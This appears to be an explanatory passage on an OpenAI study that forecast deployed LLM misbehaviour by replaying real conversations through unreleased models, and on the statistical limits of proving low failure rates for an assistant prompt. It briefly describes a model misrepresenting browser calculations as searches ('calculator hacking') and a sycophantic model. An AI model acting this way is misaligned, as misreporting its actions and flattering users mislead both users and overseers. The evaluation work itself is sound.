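OpenAI has checked its forecasts of model misbehaviour against what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took recent ChatGPT conversations with personal identifiers removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. A grading model then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers graded real traffic the same way. The study covers four GPT-5 models and about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their final predictions after release but before seeing the outcomes.

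OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast of a rate was off by a factor of 1.5. The direction of a change was easier to predict. The simulation got it right in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a prohibited kind of content changed by at least a factor of 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, got it right in seven. This is direct evidence that a suite of old failures predicts behavior in real use poorly.

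The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2. Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It did beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. This result is more relevant to patches, which are meant to change a rate, though the study compared models rather than prompts.

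To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own live conversations and compared the results with the originals. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test software and the live product. Without those differences, the worst error would have been about a factor of 2.5. The simulated conversations did look realistic, since GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of live conversations and nearly 100% of traditional evaluations.

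The company could use the same method by replaying logged conversations through the new prompt, with the billing data as it stood at the time. Customers would never see the replies, so the test wouldn't expose anyone to a disclosure. But each replay tests only the next reply, and the assistant's earlier messages were generated under the old prompt. The method also can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its version to work for behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

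Williams and colleagues also put an upper limit on how common any unnamed kind of misbehaviour could be. They assumed that their automated audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and that there were no more than ten such kinds. Under these assumptions, an audit of about 700,000 sampled replies could rule out any new kind more common than about 3 in 100,000. The audit found no new kinds for GPT-5.4. The main evidence for its sensitivity is that it would have detected calculator hacking, a fairly common behaviour, before GPT-5.1 came out.

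### What release can't provide

A company that relies on complaints instead of grading has much weaker evidence. If one affected customer in 20 would complain, a week of 3,500 conversations without a complaint supports an upper limit on the failure rate of only 1.7%. The share who complain also depends on the failure. A customer who sees a stranger's address may not realise what it is, and the stranger will probably never know it was shown. Users may even reward a failure, as the good A/B results for the sycophantic GPT-4o suggest.

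Some harms are unacceptable even once, and a rollout can detect them only by letting them happen. If the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a week-long rollout at 1% has a 30% chance of producing at least one disclosure and a 70% chance of producing none, even though the prompt is still dangerous. For such failures, changing the software is better than gathering more evidence about the prompt. If the billing system gives the assistant only the current customer's records, the assistant has no other customer's address to disclose.

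Less serious failures leave time to gather evidence, but the system may change before there is enough. Supporting a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate takes about 30,000 conversations without a failure, or 60 days at a 1% rollout with every conversation graded. If the provider updates the model or the team adds lines to the prompt during that time, the count has to start again. In OpenAI's data, rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in service than between one model and the next, partly because the company kept updating the system prompt. A team that edits its prompt every week collects at most 3,500 conversations per version at a 1% rollout, so it can't bound any one version's failure rate below 0.086%.
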